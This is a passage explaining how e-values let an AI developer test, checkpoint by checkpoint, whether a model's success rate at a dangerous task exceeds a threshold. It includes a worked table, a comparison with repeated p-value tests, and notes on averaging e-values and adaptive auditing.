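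Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model succeeds in no more than 10 percent of attempts at a dangerous task, and the developer worries about a rate of 20 percent. Each success is twice as probable at 20 percent as at 10, so it doubles the e-value. Each failure is 8/9 as probable, so it multiplies the e-value by 8/9. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures,

$$E=2^{s}\times\left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^{f}$$

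If the true rate is 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. The table shows five checkpoints with 20 attempts each.

| Checkpoint | Successes out of 20 | Multiplier from this checkpoint | E-value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 6 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.47 | 84.8 |

The developer raises the alarm after the fifth checkpoint. If it had given each checkpoint its own 5 percent test, 5 successes out of 20 would have been enough for an alarm. With a true rate of 10 percent at every checkpoint, it would then have raised at least one false alarm about 20 percent of the time over five checkpoints, and about 59 percent of the time over 20 checkpoints.

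The same method works with any standard of evidence. For 5 sigma, the e-value would have to reach about 3.5 million, which would take five more checkpoints as alarming as the fourth. The developer might have finished training the model by then.

A long harmless record can delay the alarm. If the first ten checkpoints each had 2 successes, the e-value would fall to about 0.0007. If the model then suddenly improved to 6 successes out of 20, the alarm would come only after five more checkpoints. The developer could shorten this delay to three checkpoints by dividing its stake in advance among 20 bets, one starting at each planned checkpoint, and averaging them.

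*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another. A developer could therefore average the e-values from ten overlapping hacking tests without working out how closely the tests are related. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values in a method that lets outside auditors concentrate on a model's apparent weak spots as they find them, and stop whenever they choose, while still controlling the false-alarm rate.

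Grosso and colleagues don't recommend replacing p-values with e-values when physicists analyse a fixed set of data, because the extra flexibility of e-values brings little benefit there. The usual cut-off for e-values is also cautious, so it tends to miss more real effects than a p-value designed for the same data. A developer that runs one large trial can keep using p-values, while one that tests a model every week during training has good reason to switch to e-values. Either way, the guarantee covers only errors due to chance, not those due to leaked questions or poor elicitation.
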